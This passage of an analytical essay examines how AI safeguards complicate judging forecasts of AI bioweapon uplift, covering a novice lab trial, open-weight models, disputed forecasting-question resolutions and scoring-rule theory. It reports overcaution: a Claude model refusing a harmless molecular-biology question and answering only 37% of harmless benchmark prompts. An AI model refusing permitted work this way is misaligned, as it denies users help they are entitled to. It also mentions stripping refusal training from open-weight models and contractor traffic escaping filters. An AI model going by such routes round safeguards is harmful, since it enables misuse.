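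Anthropic had also reworded the threshold for novel weapons, which now depends on whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. Mowshowitz worries that the new wording leaves out other ways a model might help. Forecasts published under the old wording may also no longer have a finding to match them, so they could go undecided even if the tests improved.

The report also disclosed a large gap in the safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company did not apply its biological classifiers to contractors' traffic for eleven months. The contractors rated the models' answers, and an "internal use" flag had exempted their conversations. About 50,000 people were involved, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse.

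Anthropic thought that its classifiers covered those 50,000 people, but they were using unfiltered models. An outsider who made the same assumption would have misjudged what these people could get from the models. Nobody seems to have misused the unfiltered models, but this does not show that the filters were unnecessary, because people paid to rate answers are not a good sample of would-be attackers. Attackers do exist, since Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) lists biological misuse among the activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. However, their attempts do not show that the models could have got them any closer to a weapon.

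## Telling an averted danger from a false alarm

The strongest objection to taking self-defeating forecasts seriously is that anyone whose warning about a model fails to come true can say the company acted on it, whether or not the danger was real.

People can also mistake an averted danger for a false alarm, because successful precautions leave little harm to see. This is called the preparedness paradox. For example, before 1 January 2000, programmers repaired a great deal of software that stored years as two digits and might have failed on that date. Little went wrong, and some people later called the repairs an overreaction.

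A year without harm doesn't show whether a warning averted a danger or was a false alarm. If a perfect filter kept novices from getting any help from the model, they would have done no harm with it whether or not it was dangerous. Someone who thought before the release that the model had a 50% chance of being dangerous should therefore still think so a year later. The expert who says the warning worked and the sceptic who says there was nothing to worry about both need other evidence.

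Some of the evidence has to be written down before the outcome is known. If the expert said when publishing the 80% figure that it assumed no filter, nobody can accuse the expert of inventing that excuse afterwards. It also helps if the company has recorded in advance which test results would make it add a filter. One of the organisers of the 2025 laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), found predictions registered in advance very useful and advised AI companies to think early about which results should trigger safeguards.

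If an expert wrote the condition in advance, the excuse is honest, but the expert may still have overrated the model. To check, someone has to test the model with its safeguards off or find a similar model that people can use without them. For the year 2000 bug, an engineer could have run an unrepaired copy of a program with its clock set forward. The cleanest comparison in AI is between models that researchers trained with and without data filtering, but those models were too weak to be dangerous. The laboratory trial used the leading models of its time.

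### What the laboratory trial measured

Hong and colleagues ran the trial between June and August 2025 for Active Site, a research nonprofit. The 153 novices had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. About four in five were undergraduates, and half were from the biological sciences. They had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives success rates for each task, including a warm-up exercise and an extra task at the end.

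| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extra) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

AI seems to have helped most with growing cells. The difference on that task fell just short of statistical significance, but people with AI succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded and 63% of those without it, a significant difference. But Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks, so one significant result is weaker evidence than it would be if they had tested only one.

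Participants with AI became less convinced over the eight weeks that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

Hong and colleagues chose the trial's size by assuming that about 19% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 40% with it. At the completion rate they observed without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Their pooled estimate for the three core tasks was a factor of 1.3, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to about 2.4. This is decent evidence against a dramatic effect, but it doesn't rule out a modest one in either direction.

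Some features of the trial could have hidden what the models could do. 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded a photograph for it to analyse, although pictures might help with troubleshooting. But participants who used the chatbots more did no better at growing cells, so the problem wasn't simply that people asked too little. Other features made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, split the work into separate tasks, and chose a virus that is simpler to make than influenza.

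The models in the trial included Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released a month earlier under precautionary protections, so the trial is some evidence about what those protections averted. Many participants had backgrounds close to the "basic technical backgrounds" in Anthropic's threshold, and they could use Opus 4 and rival models without the classifiers. They got modest help at best. The classifiers on Opus 4 therefore probably did not prevent much successful laboratory work by novices in the summer of 2025. They may have prevented more in areas the trial left out, such as planning an attack or acquiring a pathogen.

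### Why safeguards cannot explain the forecasters' miss

The median forecaster in the survey by Parry and colleagues had expected 27% to finish with AI and 12% without it. For several reasons, none of the forecasters could have credibly claimed that the danger was real but safeguards averted it.

The forecasters overrated novices as well as models. The median forecaster expected almost twice as many people without AI to finish as actually did. Chatbot safeguards can't explain that part of the error, because those people weren't using a chatbot.

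The forecasts also came too late for a developer to respond by weakening the models, which participants had already used for most of the trial. Active Site first told the Forecasting Research Institute about the trial in August 2025, when at least five of its eight weeks were over.

The models in the trial ran with fewer protections than the public versions. Hong and colleagues report that the safety classifiers were off, and Parry and colleagues report that some relevant models had their biosecurity safeguards removed. Neither group mentions undoing the models' training to refuse, so a few refusals may have remained. But the tasks used ordinary cells and a harmless virus, which give little cause for refusal, and the participants' chat records contain a lot of wrong advice. Data filtering is also an unlikely explanation, since METR notes that o3, one of the models in the trial, had beaten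 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

These forecasts were wrong from the start, and many of the forecasters took the result seriously. Parry and colleagues went back to all 77, and 65 answered. Of these, 26 had lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 had not changed it and nine had raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. That is a small change, but one trial of novices using mid-2025 chatbots shouldn't greatly change anyone's estimate of the risk from all causes in 2028.

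### What the trial leaves open about newer models

Sceptics of AI-enabled bioweapons often argue that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing the work and can't easily put into words. The trial seems at first to support this argument. The models had outscored virologists on a written test, but novices who could consult the models mostly failed at the laboratory work.

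The failures had another cause as well. Assembling DNA was the one task at which people with AI did worse, and it began with a step that needed no manual skill, choosing the right pieces from a set of 17. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people with AI who requested materials as having chosen correctly. Since only 12 went on to succeed, clumsiness in the lab looked like the main obstacle. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the participants' notebooks and found that many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, only 29 people used the right pieces with a method that could have worked. The success rate in the hands-on part may therefore have been as high as

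$$\frac{12}{29} \approx 41\%.$$

If better advice had put all 60 people on the right track and 41% of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes, or 32% of the 77 people with AI, twice the actual rate. This estimate is optimistic, because those who chose the right pieces may also have been better in the lab. But Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle badly written questions better, so a forecast could easily be right about these models even if it was wrong about those from mid-2025.

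In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further and argue that basic lab skills were never much of a barrier. They estimate that a beginner needs only weeks, even without supervision, to learn manual techniques such as measuring liquids and keeping samples sterile, but years of experience to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. The trial's results partly support this. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow human cells, which experts had expected to be hard, but only 12% of that group produced a virus. If AI supplies more of the experienced judgement, the remaining manual skills may not hold novices back for long, but that is still a prediction.

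Studies done entirely at a computer already find much larger effects. In the Scale Labs experiment, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary on the experiment, notes that the raw scores were only about 5% without AI and 17% with it, so the novices with AI were still wrong most of the time. On a virology test, they averaged 28% and leading experts 22%, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The novices may have had older models, but they also probably got much less out of AI than it could offer. As people get more practice with AI, uplift could grow even if the models stay the same.

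The missing evidence is a repeat of the laboratory trial with newer models. METR proposes running one about every six months. The first cost $1.9 million, which a large AI company could easily afford, but it took four people more than a year to set up and run, and developers released four leading models while the experiment was running. After learning the 2025 result, Parry and colleagues' forecasters gave median estimates that 7% of participants with AI would finish in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. These estimates may be too low, because the forecasters made them before Rodriguez and colleagues had traced so many of the failures to bad advice.

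### Open-weight models as a comparison group

When nobody outside a company can test its model with the safeguards off, outsiders can test an open-weight model of similar ability as a partial substitute. Users can remove the open-weight model's refusal training and run it on their own computers. Its developer then has little insight into what they do with it, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

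The best open-weight models are not far behind. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's estimate that the gap was about 4.4 months in September 2026. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but the research group Epoch AI had reached a similar figure. These estimates are for general ability, and the gap in biology could be larger or smaller.

In a small test from the same month, reported in *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), two researchers asked several models how a chemical used to prepare patients' samples for genetic sequencing works. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. All four open-weight models answered. An expert in the technique gave the best answers, from Kimi K3 and a DeepSeek model, a score of 85%, and gave Claude Opus 5 75%. The test had only one harmless question and one judge, so it can't show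 how much the open models would help with a weapon, but it suggests that they are competent in ordinary molecular biology.

The gap in safeguards can be much wider. For *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) wrote 398 hazardous biology prompts that a model should refuse for ordinary users and 144 harmless or borderline ones that it should answer. They report that some models on the market freely give out high-risk information while others refuse harmless questions. Opus 5.5 is at the cautious end. According to SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), it refused about 99% of the hazardous prompts in October and early November, and on 29 October it answered only 37% of the harmless ones. A week later it answered 57% of the harmless ones, while its refusal rate on hazardous prompts hardly changed.

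Testing the same model before and after its safeguards change can provide a closer comparison than testing any open-weight model. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of hazardous prompts rose from 46% to 74%, but nearly all the later refusals came from a filter outside the model, so its underlying capability was probably unchanged. A forecaster who had predicted that Gemini would answer most of these prompts would have been right before the filter and wrong after it, and could point to the filter as the reason. To call the forecast self-defeating, the forecaster would still have to show that its publication led Google to add the filter. Safeguards can also weaken. Grok 4.7's refusals fell from 88.5% to about 80% in a month, so a forecast about deployed behaviour needs to specify a date.

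Open-weight models make a less exact comparison because they come out later than the closed models they resemble, their developers train them on different data, and some developers filter hazardous biology out of that data. The largest are also hard to run privately. Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3 takes up about 1.5 terabytes, and that the best open model that runs on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below the leading model on a general index. Most people therefore rent access to the largest models from a hosting company, which could add filters or keep records. Renting is cheap, though, and all the answers in the molecular biology comparison cost $4.59 in total.

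The comparison would be most useful in a trial. Researchers could give one group of novices an open-weight model with its refusal training removed and another group only the internet, and set both groups the harmless tasks from 2025. If the model made no difference, a warning about an equally capable closed model was probably a false alarm, at least for novices in a lab. If it helped a great deal, the closed model's filter probably did keep such help from novices, but only for the few months until the open model came out and offered the same help.

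### Why the absence of attacks settles so little

Watching for attacks is a poor substitute for running trials, because people can draw opposite conclusions from the same record. Open-weight models have been available for years, and nobody is known to have used one to cause an epidemic. A sceptic might conclude that the warnings were unfounded, while someone who favours safeguards might credit the filters on the best closed models.

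Biological attacks were very rare before chatbots existed, which is a problem for both arguments. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that most people don't want to commit terrorism, and that the few who do seldom have the expertise and resources to make a biological weapon. Even if AI supplied some of what they lack, attempts might still be years apart.

Some rough numbers show how little a quiet year proves. Suppose the yearly chance of a major epidemic caused by people is 0.3% if no available model can help novices and 1.5% if one can, which are close to the medians in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of experts. An observer who starts out thinking the two cases equally likely, and then sees a year with no such epidemic, should put the chance that a dangerous model is available at

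$$\frac{0.985}{0.985 + 0.997} \approx 49.7\%.$$

It would take about 90 quiet years to bring that down to 25%.

Smaller incidents are more common, but outsiders see few of them. CBS News points out that Anthropic runs Claude on a system it oversees, which is partly why it could report misuse that might have supported weapons development. Someone misusing an open-weight model at home would leave the developer no such record. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own, and rightly leaves the future risk open.

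An attack would be much stronger evidence than the absence of one, but investigators would still have to find out whether the attacker got help from a model and whether they could have managed without it.

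## When safeguards decide how a forecasting question resolves

Many forecasting questions about dangerous capabilities resolve based on what the developer announces, because announcements are public and very few people can test an unprotected model. But developers sometimes announce safeguards before they know whether a model is dangerous, and whoever resolves the question then has to decide how to count the precaution.

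### OpenAI's "pre-mitigation" score

The Metaculus question *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI…* (2024) opened in December 2024. It would resolve Yes if, by the end of 2025, OpenAI reported a model with a "pre-mitigation" score of High or above for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk. By July 2025, nine forecasters had put the chance at 40%. The question came from a survey on AI progress whose 421 respondents gave a median forecast of 30%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

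A "pre-mitigation" score is OpenAI's score for a model before safeguards. A question about the post-mitigation score would have been nearly pointless, because OpenAI's framework at the time allowed it to release a model only if that score was medium or below. Because the question specified "pre-mitigation", adding a classifier could not change the answer.

The question's wording did not account for OpenAI changing its scores. In April 2025 the company replaced the framework with one that has no CBRN category. The nearest equivalent is a High threshold for biological and chemical capability, which leaves out radiological and nuclear risks. In May, the survey's organisers wrote in *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) that they would have to resolve the question as ambiguous.

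They resolved it Yes in the final results. Epoch AI, which wrote up the results with them, explains that GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old definition of High, under which a model could qualify by giving anyone with basic training in a relevant field enough help to create a CBRN threat. But in July 2026, Metaculus still showed its copy of the question as unresolved, with a forecast of 10%. Metaculus had resolved companion questions on cybersecurity and model autonomy as Yes. Those were easier to resolve because OpenAI had given models the necessary scores before it dropped the old framework. The survey's question on persuasion, which had a median forecast of 40%, ended without an answer because OpenAI had stopped tracking that risk.

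The 10% forecast makes sense if forecasters took the wording literally, since OpenAI no longer gave CBRN scores. Resolving the question as Yes fits its purpose better, because the new threshold also concerns what a model can do without safeguards. But that resolution is weaker evidence for Epoch AI's conclusion that forecasters underestimated how much models could help non-experts. OpenAI had been treating models as High as a precaution since ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, so a forecaster could have judged the models accurately and still given Yes too low a probability by underestimating OpenAI's caution. Some respondents did expect the company to underreport its scores.

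The same doubt affects a question written for the new framework. Metaculus' *When will OpenAI first report…* (2025) opened on 1 July 2025, and its only forecaster expected the first High model in biology and chemistry in April 2026. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, which it treated as High, 16 days after the question opened, but the question was still open in October. The forecast was about nine months too late if "treated as High" counts as a report, but it could still have been right if it doesn't.

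### Was Claude Opus 4 an ASL-3 model?

Manifold is a site where people bet play money on questions, and the person who writes a question usually decides how it resolves. Several questions concerned ASL-3, Anthropic's third AI Safety Level. Their creators had to decide whether Claude Opus 4 counted, because Anthropic released it in May 2025 with ASL-3 protections as a precaution.

Zvi Mowshowitz created the Manifold question *Will any LLM released by EOY 2025 be dangerously ASL-3 as defined by Anthropic?* and resolved it Yes on 23 May. One trader objected that the question was about a model's capabilities, not the safety measures around it. Mowshowitz replied that if Anthropic had to deploy the ASL-3 precautions, that made the model ASL-3. The rules allowed this because they relied on the creator's best judgement, with a lot of weight on Anthropic's statements.

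Manifold's *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3* left its creator less freedom, because it required Anthropic to say so "clearly, credibly, and without hedging" by the end of 2025. Traders gave this a 72% chance in April 2025 and 89% after the release of Opus 4. The creator was about to resolve the question Yes when somebody pointed out that Anthropic had specifically not claimed that Opus 4 was over the threshold. The creator agreed that this was hedging and decided to wait for a final determination.

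A third creator treated the same announcement differently in two Manifold questions. *When will there first be an AI system that qualifies as ASL-3* allowed any credible research institution to make the disclosure, and the creator provisionally accepted Anthropic's announcement about Opus 4. That question resolved six months later. The other question required Anthropic itself to have found that a model qualified, and the creator called Opus 4 "a bit dicey" and did not count it. In November 2025 the creator decided that Claude Opus 4.5 did count, and also named it as the first ASL-3 model in Manifold's *How many FLOPs will go into training the first ASL-3 model*. As evidence, the creator quoted Anthropic's statement that it had "determined ASL-3 safeguards were appropriate". That is firmer than what Anthropic said about Opus 4, but it is still about safeguards.

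The creators disagreed partly because Anthropic had changed what "ASL-3" meant. Under its 2023 policy, a model was ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks, or if it showed "low-level autonomous capabilities". Since October 2024, the term has referred only to groups of safeguards, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). So by Anthropic's usage in May 2025, a model could have ASL-3 protections but could not itself be ASL-3. The Manifold questions still relied on the 2023 definition.

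A model could also meet that definition without any skill in biology. Mowshowitz had said autonomy would count if reasonable people were tempted to give a model real tasks with real stakes. People were already giving Claude programming work in 2025, so there was a decent case for Yes even if Opus 4 could not help anyone make a weapon. But Anthropic had changed the definition and no longer treated autonomy at that level as a reason for ASL-3 protections, so it was unlikely to announce that a model had qualified this way.

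### One safeguard, two opposite effects

When activating safeguards counts as Yes, the same warning can help fulfil a forecast of the announcement and defeat a forecast of harm. In the earlier example of a company that responds gradually, an expert who publishes 0.6 instead of 0.2 makes activation three times as likely and lowers the true risk from 0.5 to 0.3.

An observer can't safely infer danger from the announcement or a false alarm from the lack of harm. Making both inferences leads to contradictory conclusions about a single decision by the company. A company that can't rule out a capability may activate safeguards on a harmless model, and the question will still resolve Yes.

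FutureSearch's *Will Anthropic make a formal public ASL-4-equivalent capability-threshold determination* has a clause of this kind. The question resolves Yes if, before 21 May 2027, Anthropic formally states that a model crosses one of its next thresholds, or if it activates "equivalent next-tier safeguards". FutureSearch considers activation the more likely route, so its 78% is largely a forecast about safeguards. Oddly, Anthropic could produce a Yes by switching on better monitoring, but its November filing doesn't settle the question, because it declared the AI research threshold met without naming a model.

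It may also be hard to tell when Anthropic has activated the next tier. For novel biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as its ASL-3 ones, applied to more uses of the model. That could mean the same kind of classifier with a longer list of topics, which the company might reasonably describe as a routine update. FutureSearch thinks Anthropic may prefer to describe it that way because, as a newly public company, it may be more cautious about legal liability.

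The cost of the safeguards also affects the announcement. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that, in Anthropic's view, its old policy gave it a reason not to declare the higher thresholds met, because doing so would have required very expensive protections or even a pause. The ASL-3 protections, by contrast, were ready when Opus 4 came out. Traders betting on an announcement therefore had to judge both how capable Anthropic's models were and how far it had got with its safeguards.

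### Questions stranded by a rewrite

A developer can also make a question unanswerable by abolishing the level it is about. In June 2025 Metaculus opened *When will Anthropic first report … CBRN risk level 4?* (2025), for which three forecasters estimated 16 October 2027. A week later it opened a similar question about AI research, for which two forecasters expected level 4 in August 2027 and level 5 in February 2028. The questions were to stay open until 2036 and 2041, but Anthropic dropped the levels in February 2026.

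Some of the old levels have rough successors. Williams and Freund explain that the new AI research threshold in February was close to the old level 5, a dramatic acceleration of progress, but that nothing replaced level 4, the ability to do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Even for level 5, it is unclear whether Anthropic's November determination should count, because forecasters were asked when Anthropic would report that an AI system had reached the level, and the determination was not about any particular system.

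CBRN level 4 is harder to match to a current threshold. It covered models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons programme, for example by speeding up existing processes. The current threshold for novel weapons covers models that can substitute for one of the few world-leading specialists such weapons require. A model that helped a state make known nerve agents much faster could have met the old definition but not the new one. No current threshold covers a model that helps only with nuclear weapons.

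Metaculus also had a question on when Anthropic would reach ASL-4 overall. The five traders on Manifold's copy, *When will Anthropic reach or surpass ASL-4*, gave a 20% chance of this happening before the first half of 2027 and 63% before the second half of 2030. These figures deserve little trust, because the traders also rated it slightly less likely before the second half of 2028 than before the first half, and an event can't be less likely to happen by a later deadline.

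ASL-4 was an unreliable target for forecasts from the start. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes Anthropic's 2023 promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards. Yet Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.5* reported that by November 2025 the company expected to treat future models as ASL-4 for autonomy in practice. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 was below level 4 for AI research, but that it was getting harder to rule out that level with confidence. Two weeks later, Anthropic had dropped the level. A forecaster who had expected Anthropic to report reaching it soon may have been right about the models, but will probably never get credit for it.

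Some questions about an abolished level can still be resolved. Another Manifold question, *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-4 or higher*, stood at 7% and was to resolve No if Anthropic made no such announcement by the end of 2025. That rule guarantees an answer, but the answer is No both when the level has no definition and when the model is safe.

### Wording a question that survives the response

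A question about underlying capability should specify the model with its safeguards off, as the term "pre-mitigation" did. If the question is about what users can get, it should specify the released version and which users. Either kind of question should also specify what a precaution counts as. The Manifold disputes would have been much easier to settle if the creators had listed separate outcomes for a developer that finds the capability, one that finds it absent, and one that activates safeguards because it can't tell.

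A forecasting question should specify the date of any definitions it uses. Manifold's *Which High-risk threshold as defined by OpenAI will be reached first by an LLM* uses OpenAI's definitions as they stood on 19 December 2023, so OpenAI's new framework could not change what the question meant. It also counts models that OpenAI never releases, so holding back a model would not change the answer. However, OpenAI no longer tests its models against those definitions, so somebody else has to judge whether a model meets them. The question should name that person or group in advance.

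A question also works better if it depends on when a model gained the capability, not when the company announced it. Manifold's *When will Anthropic first train an AI system that they claim qualifies as ASL-3* uses the date the model finished training, so the answer doesn't change if the company spends six months checking its results. The creator would cancel the question if Anthropic adopted a policy against disclosing the result. Cancelling is fairer than a default No, but it introduces a bias because a company that has activated safeguards has little reason to finish testing. A rule that cancels untested cases would therefore discard many of the models that were close to the threshold. A panel that has to decide on the available evidence would keep more of them.

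Having outsiders resolve a question avoids some of these problems. Manifold's *Will AI provide significant uplift to CBRN threat creation for high-school educated people* stood at 70% with only six traders. One way it can resolve Yes is if a body such as the UK's AI safety institute states that AI has materially lowered the barriers for non-experts. No single developer can decide that by relabelling its own model. But the wording doesn't specify whether the AI is judged with its safeguards on, so a good filter could still make the answer No.

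It would be better to ask the expert in the original example whether, by a fixed date, a published trial will find that novices using the company's model complete a stated set of harmless laboratory tasks at least twice as often as novices with only the internet. The trial would use a version of the model without classifiers or refusal training. If nobody ran the trial, a panel named in the question would decide the answer. A second question could cover the released version. The company could then add filters without affecting the answer about capability.

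The company could still affect that answer by filtering virology out of the training data. Naming an already trained model in the question would prevent this, but a warning about that model would come too late to change what it learned.

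## Why ordinary scoring misjudges these forecasts

Careful wording can make it clear whether a forecast came true, but a forecaster may still score badly for a warning that a company heeded. People usually defend measures like the Brier score on the grounds that forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. This has been proved only for forecasts that don't change what happens.

### What makes a scoring rule proper

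Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but publishes p. Write S(p, q) for the score the forecaster should then expect, counting higher scores as better. A scoring rule is proper if

$$S(q, q) \ge S(p, q) \quad \text{for every } p \text{ and } q,$$

so that no other report has a higher expected score than the honest one. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse.

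The Brier score is strictly proper, once one allows for lower scores being better. Its expected value is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The term (p − q)² is the square of the forecaster's error, and it is zero when p equals q. The term q(1 − q) measures how unpredictable the event is, from 0.25 for a coin toss to nearly zero for an event that is almost certain. As long as q is fixed, the forecaster can reduce only the error, and does so by reporting an honest estimate of q.

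The definition compares an honest report with a dishonest one for the same q. If publishing p changes the probability to f(p), the two reports lead to different probabilities, and the expected Brier score becomes

$$(p - f(p))^2 + f(p)(1 - f(p)).$$

The forecaster now affects both terms, and may accept a larger error in exchange for a more predictable event.

Boeken and colleagues point out that most research on scoring rules assumes a forecast can't affect the event it predicts. They found the assumption stated in a 1956 paper by John McCarthy, which supposes that neither the forecaster nor the person who asks for the forecast can influence the event. The assumption fails when a company asks an expert about its own model and then adds a filter, because the company that asked for the forecast can influence the event.

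### Two forecasters and one warning

Take the earlier model with a 0.6 risk of some harmful event without safeguards and a 0.1 risk with them. The company adds safeguards if it reads any forecast of at least 0.3. Ana publishes 0.6 and Ben publishes 0.1. Because of Ana's warning, the company adds the safeguards, and the risk falls to 0.1. Their expected Brier scores are

$$\text{Ana: } (0.6-0.1)^2 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.34, \qquad \text{Ben: } (0.1-0.1)^2 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09.$$

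Ben looks like a much better forecaster than Ana only because the company believed Ana's forecast and acted on it, which made Ben's forecast right. If Ben had been the only one to publish, the company would have done nothing, the risk would have stayed at 0.6, and Ben's expected score would have been 0.49.

Ben's score is 0.09 whatever his reason for saying 0.1, but the reason matters. If he thought the model was harmless, the good score is luck. If he foresaw that the company would listen to Ana, he deserves some credit for understanding the company well.

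Each forecaster would rather leave the warning to the other, and if both do, nobody warns the company. A crowd has a similar problem. Suppose the company decides whether to add safeguards based on the combined forecast of a thousand users of a forecasting platform. If they all expect safeguards, they all enter 0.1, and the company adds none. If they all expect no safeguards, they all enter 0.6, and the company adds them, so what the users expected is wrong in both cases.

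Forecasters judged on accuracy also have less reason to study the model. *Optimal Information Acquisition Under Intervention* points out that if policymakers will hold an outcome steady whatever happens, a forecaster can predict it without learning anything about the economy. Likewise, if the company is sure to add safeguards that bring the risk to 0.1, Ben can publish 0.1 without running any tests. Somebody still has to find out whether the model is dangerous, but Ben gets no credit for doing so.

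### The best-scoring report is the trigger

Now suppose there is only one forecaster, who knows all these numbers and wants the best expected score.

| Published forecast | True risk | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.49 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| Just under 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.13 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.34 |

The forecaster thinks the risk of harm is 0.6 if the company does nothing and 0.1 if the forecast triggers the company's safeguards. The forecast with the best expected score is 0.3, which matches neither estimate. It triggers the safeguards with the smallest scoring penalty, and the safeguards make the harm unlikely and therefore easier to predict.

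In this example the incentive doesn't harm the public, because the company protects the model. But the company learns very little about the size of the danger. A forecaster who put the risk without safeguards at 0.35 would publish 0.3, and so would one who put it at 0.9. The company might want to pause in the second case, but it couldn't distinguish it from the first.

A frank warning of 0.6 even has a slightly worse expected score than 0.29, a number that would leave the model unprotected.

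The same incentive can produce false alarms. Suppose another model carries a risk of 0.2 without safeguards and 0.1 with them. If the forecaster publishes 0.2, the company does nothing and the forecast is correct, with an expected score of 0.16. If the forecaster exaggerates to 0.3, the company adds safeguards that its own rule doesn't require at a risk of 0.2, and the expected score improves to 0.13.

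### How far the best report can be from the truth

Switching to another proper scoring rule would not solve the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule, some response functions have exactly one fixed point, yet another report scores better than it. Such cases aren't rare. Under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring report for a randomly drawn smooth response function has zero probability of being a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1.

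For the Brier score and a yes-or-no event, the reason fits on one line. If the response function is smooth and the best report p is not 0 or 1, then

$$p - f(p) = f'(p)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right),$$

where f′(p) is the slope of the response function, or how much the true probability moves when the published forecast rises a little. The error on the left is zero only if a small change in the forecast has no influence or the best report happens to be exactly 50%.

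The error can be small enough that few people would mind it. When the company responded gradually, with f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p, the correct forecast was 0.4, which has an expected score of 0.24. The report that scores best is 0.425, with an expected score of 0.239. It leads to a true risk of 0.3875, so the error is under four percentage points.

Oesterheld and colleagues also give an upper bound on the error. For the Brier score and a yes-or-no event, the bound is the steepest slope of f multiplied by the distance between the report and one half. That distance is at most one half, so if the steepest slope is 0.5, the error is at most 25 percentage points.

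The bound requires the response to have a finite slope, which a sharp trigger doesn't have. The sudden drop at 0.3 is in effect infinitely steep, so the theorem gives no guarantee. The actual error there is 20 points.

Making the trigger uncertain restores the slope but can still give the forecaster a strong reason not to publish the correct number. If the trigger is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.4, the correct forecast is about 0.314, but the best-scoring report is about 0.39, which makes safeguards 96% likely and lowers the risk to 0.12. That report is off by 27 points, a larger error than when the forecaster knew the exact trigger.

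A forecaster scored on accuracy has reason to prefer a predictable outcome, whether or not it is a good one. In the earlier bank-run example, the newspaper's three correct forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% have expected Brier scores of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, where lower is better. A newspaper that cared only about its score would avoid 60% and be indifferent between the other two, even though one would probably save the bank and the other would probably ruin it.

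The size of these errors in practice is unclear. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random response functions for questions with five possible outcomes, and the average straight-line distance between the reported and true probabilities was 0.10. Their simulations of yes-or-no questions covered only forecasts that tend to fulfil themselves, so they don't give an estimate for warnings that people heed.

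### Why two outcomes can be handled and three cannot

For yes-or-no events, a specially built scoring rule can make the error as small as one likes, provided the response function has a limit on its slope. Under a smooth proper rule, the condition for the best report becomes

$$p - f(p) = f'(p)\,\frac{g(p)}{g'(p)}.$$

Here g(p) is how fast an honest forecaster's expected score rises as the event becomes more likely, which is what the forecaster stands to gain by steering. The other quantity, g′(p), is how heavy the penalty is for a small misreport near p. Oesterheld and colleagues choose a rule with

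$$g(p) = e^{Kp}, \qquad \frac{g(p)}{g'(p)} = \frac{1}{K},$$

so a large K makes the penalty outweigh the gain at every probability.

But nobody could use such a rule. Keeping the error within one percentage point when the slope is 0.5 requires K to be 50. The rule then penalizes the same small misreport about 4,000 times as heavily near a probability of two thirds as near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a tight guarantee has a similar imbalance. Using one would mean paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy on some questions and a few cents on others.

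With three outcomes, such as no uplift, modest uplift and large uplift, even an impractical scoring rule can't ensure honest forecasts. In a yes-or-no forecast, the probability can only be misreported as too high or too low, so the rule only has to penalize that one kind of change enough. With three outcomes, a forecaster can also shift probability between them to reach a different forecast that would have the same expected score if it were honest. Oesterheld and colleagues construct a response function in which each such shift moves the true probabilities towards outcomes that score better, so the forecaster gains more from the shift than it loses by misreporting.

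When a question has several possible outcomes and the forecast has a small influence on which one occurs, the error that remains under any proper scoring rule is at least roughly proportional to that influence. A better scoring rule therefore can't guarantee honest forecasts of which of several capability levels a model will reach, unless the forecasters have very little influence.

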